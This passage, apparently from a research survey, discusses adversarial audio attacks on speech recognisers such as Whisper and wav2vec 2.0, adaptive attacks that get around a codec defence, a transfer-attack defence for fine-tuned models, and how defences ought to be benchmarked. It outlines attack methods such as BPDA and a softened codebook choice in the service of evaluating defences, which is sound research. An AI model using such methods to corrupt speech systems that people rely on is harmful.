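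They then used BPDA and expectation over transformation, treating the codec as if it changed nothing. At −46 dB, with five times the noise amplitude, Whisper's WER was only about 7%. An attack that accounts for the codec and is allowed more noise should not do less damage. Athalye and colleagues treat such reversals as a warning that the attacker's gradients are misleading.

Prescott and colleagues therefore wrote a third attack, which replaces the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted mixture during the search. An entry at distance d gets a weight proportional to

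exp(−d²/τ)

If two entries have squared distances of 0.2 and 0.5, τ = 1 gives them weights of 57% and 43%. A small change in the sound then shifts the mixture, which provides a usable gradient. The attack lowers τ to 0.1, where the weights are 95% and 5% and the mixture is close to the codec's real choice. The final test uses the real codec.

This attack caused far more errors at small and medium numbers of codebooks and removed most of the medium setting's advantage, so which setting looked best had depended on the attack. Prescott and colleagues caution that they did not tune τ for each codec, so a stronger attack may exist.

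### Protecting a model fine-tuned from a public one

Nafez and colleagues defend against a narrower threat, untargeted noise that transfers from a public model to private, fine-tuned versions of it. Adversarial training, which retrains a model on adversarial audio, usually uses noise computed on the model being trained. Their method also uses noise computed on the public model, because this attacker has access to that model, and noise based on the gradients of both models. A penalty keeps the private model's internal representation of the attacked audio close to the public model's representation of the clean audio.

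Across four models and three languages, this defence cut the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training. The WER on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. The models were versions of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, none of which has a recurrent audio network.

The adaptive attacker knows the training method and applies it to their own data to build an imitation of the private model. Noise computed on the imitation gave WERs between 37% and 49% in Polish and Portuguese, averaging 43%, compared with 24% for noise from the public model. The defence still helps, but an attacker who uses the same training method can restore a good part of the damage. Nafez and colleagues had a realistic reason for not aiming to protect against direct access to the private model, and the 27.8% does not apply to that case.

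### What a fair test needs

Bounded and unbounded attacks need different measures. Projected gradient descent keeps the noise within a fixed limit, so its score should be the success rate or WER at that limit, preferably at several limits. Carlini and Wagner's attack can add noise until it succeeds, so its score should be the smallest amount of noise that worked. In Olivier and Raj's experiment, that attack raised the WER, measured against the words spoken, to 100% under every defence, but the signal-to-noise ratio it needed ranged from 27 dB down to 5 dB.

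The success rate of an unbounded attack is still a useful check on the attack itself. Athalye and colleagues argue that anything below 100% means the attack is not optimising properly. In a later comparison by Olivier and Raj, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded only 66% of the time on an undefended LSTM model, which by that rule suggests poor optimisation. Athalye and colleagues list vanishing gradients, a known problem of recurrent layers, as one cause, so a recurrent recogniser may look robust only because attacks on it optimise poorly.

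The attacker's gradients also have to pass through the defence, or through a good approximation of it. The codec study shows that a minimal attempt at this is not enough. Besides comparing attacks, a tester can check whether the loss changes during the search, as Prescott and colleagues did. Limiting the attacker to a few steps also makes no sense, because a defence that only lengthens an attack from one second to ten has not made the recogniser more robust.

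Targeted and untargeted attacks test different aspects of a defence, and most of the newer studies ran only one kind. Kühne and colleagues and *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* used targeted attacks, while Prescott and colleagues and Nafez and colleagues used untargeted ones. Blocking the attacker's target sentence is easier than recovering the original speech, since any error in the target is enough. Tests should therefore report errors against both the speech and the target, along with any loss of accuracy on clean recordings.

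Even when a study runs several attacks, averaging their success rates can understate how vulnerable a defence is. Suppose two attacks each ruin 50 of 100 recordings, with no overlap. The average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both ruins all 100. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the attack that works best on it.

### Shared attack code

Olivier and Raj released robust_speech, the closest thing to a common test bench, with their 2022 comparison. It runs on the SpeechBrain toolkit and includes projected gradient descent, the genetic and Kenansville attacks, and Carlini and Wagner's attack and its version with masked noise. They found that the ranking of models changed with the attack, so they recommend testing a new defence with several attacks and a new attack on several models.

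Other researchers have adopted the package. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses it explicitly to make its results comparable, and *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* follows its implementation.

Papers that share attack code can still use different settings. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for 5,000 steps in the 2022 comparison, 3,000 in the study of noise-augmented training and 4,000 in the precision study. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps in one experiment and 1,000 in another, with only one value in the sequence of falling noise caps. With that setting, the final noise is a poor estimate of the smallest noise that would have worked.

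The studies also measure noise differently. Yang and colleagues report relative loudness, Olivier and Raj report the signal-to-noise ratio, and the precision study uses the segmental signal-to-noise ratio. Publishing the attacked audio would let others recompute all three. Kühne and colleagues released their recordings, but fixed recordings can test a new defence only against an attacker who does not know about it. To run an adaptive test, each defender still has to add the defence to the attack code.

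The largest gap in the 2022 comparison is the absence of transducers. SpeechBrain had no pretrained transducers at the time, so Olivier and Raj left them for later work.
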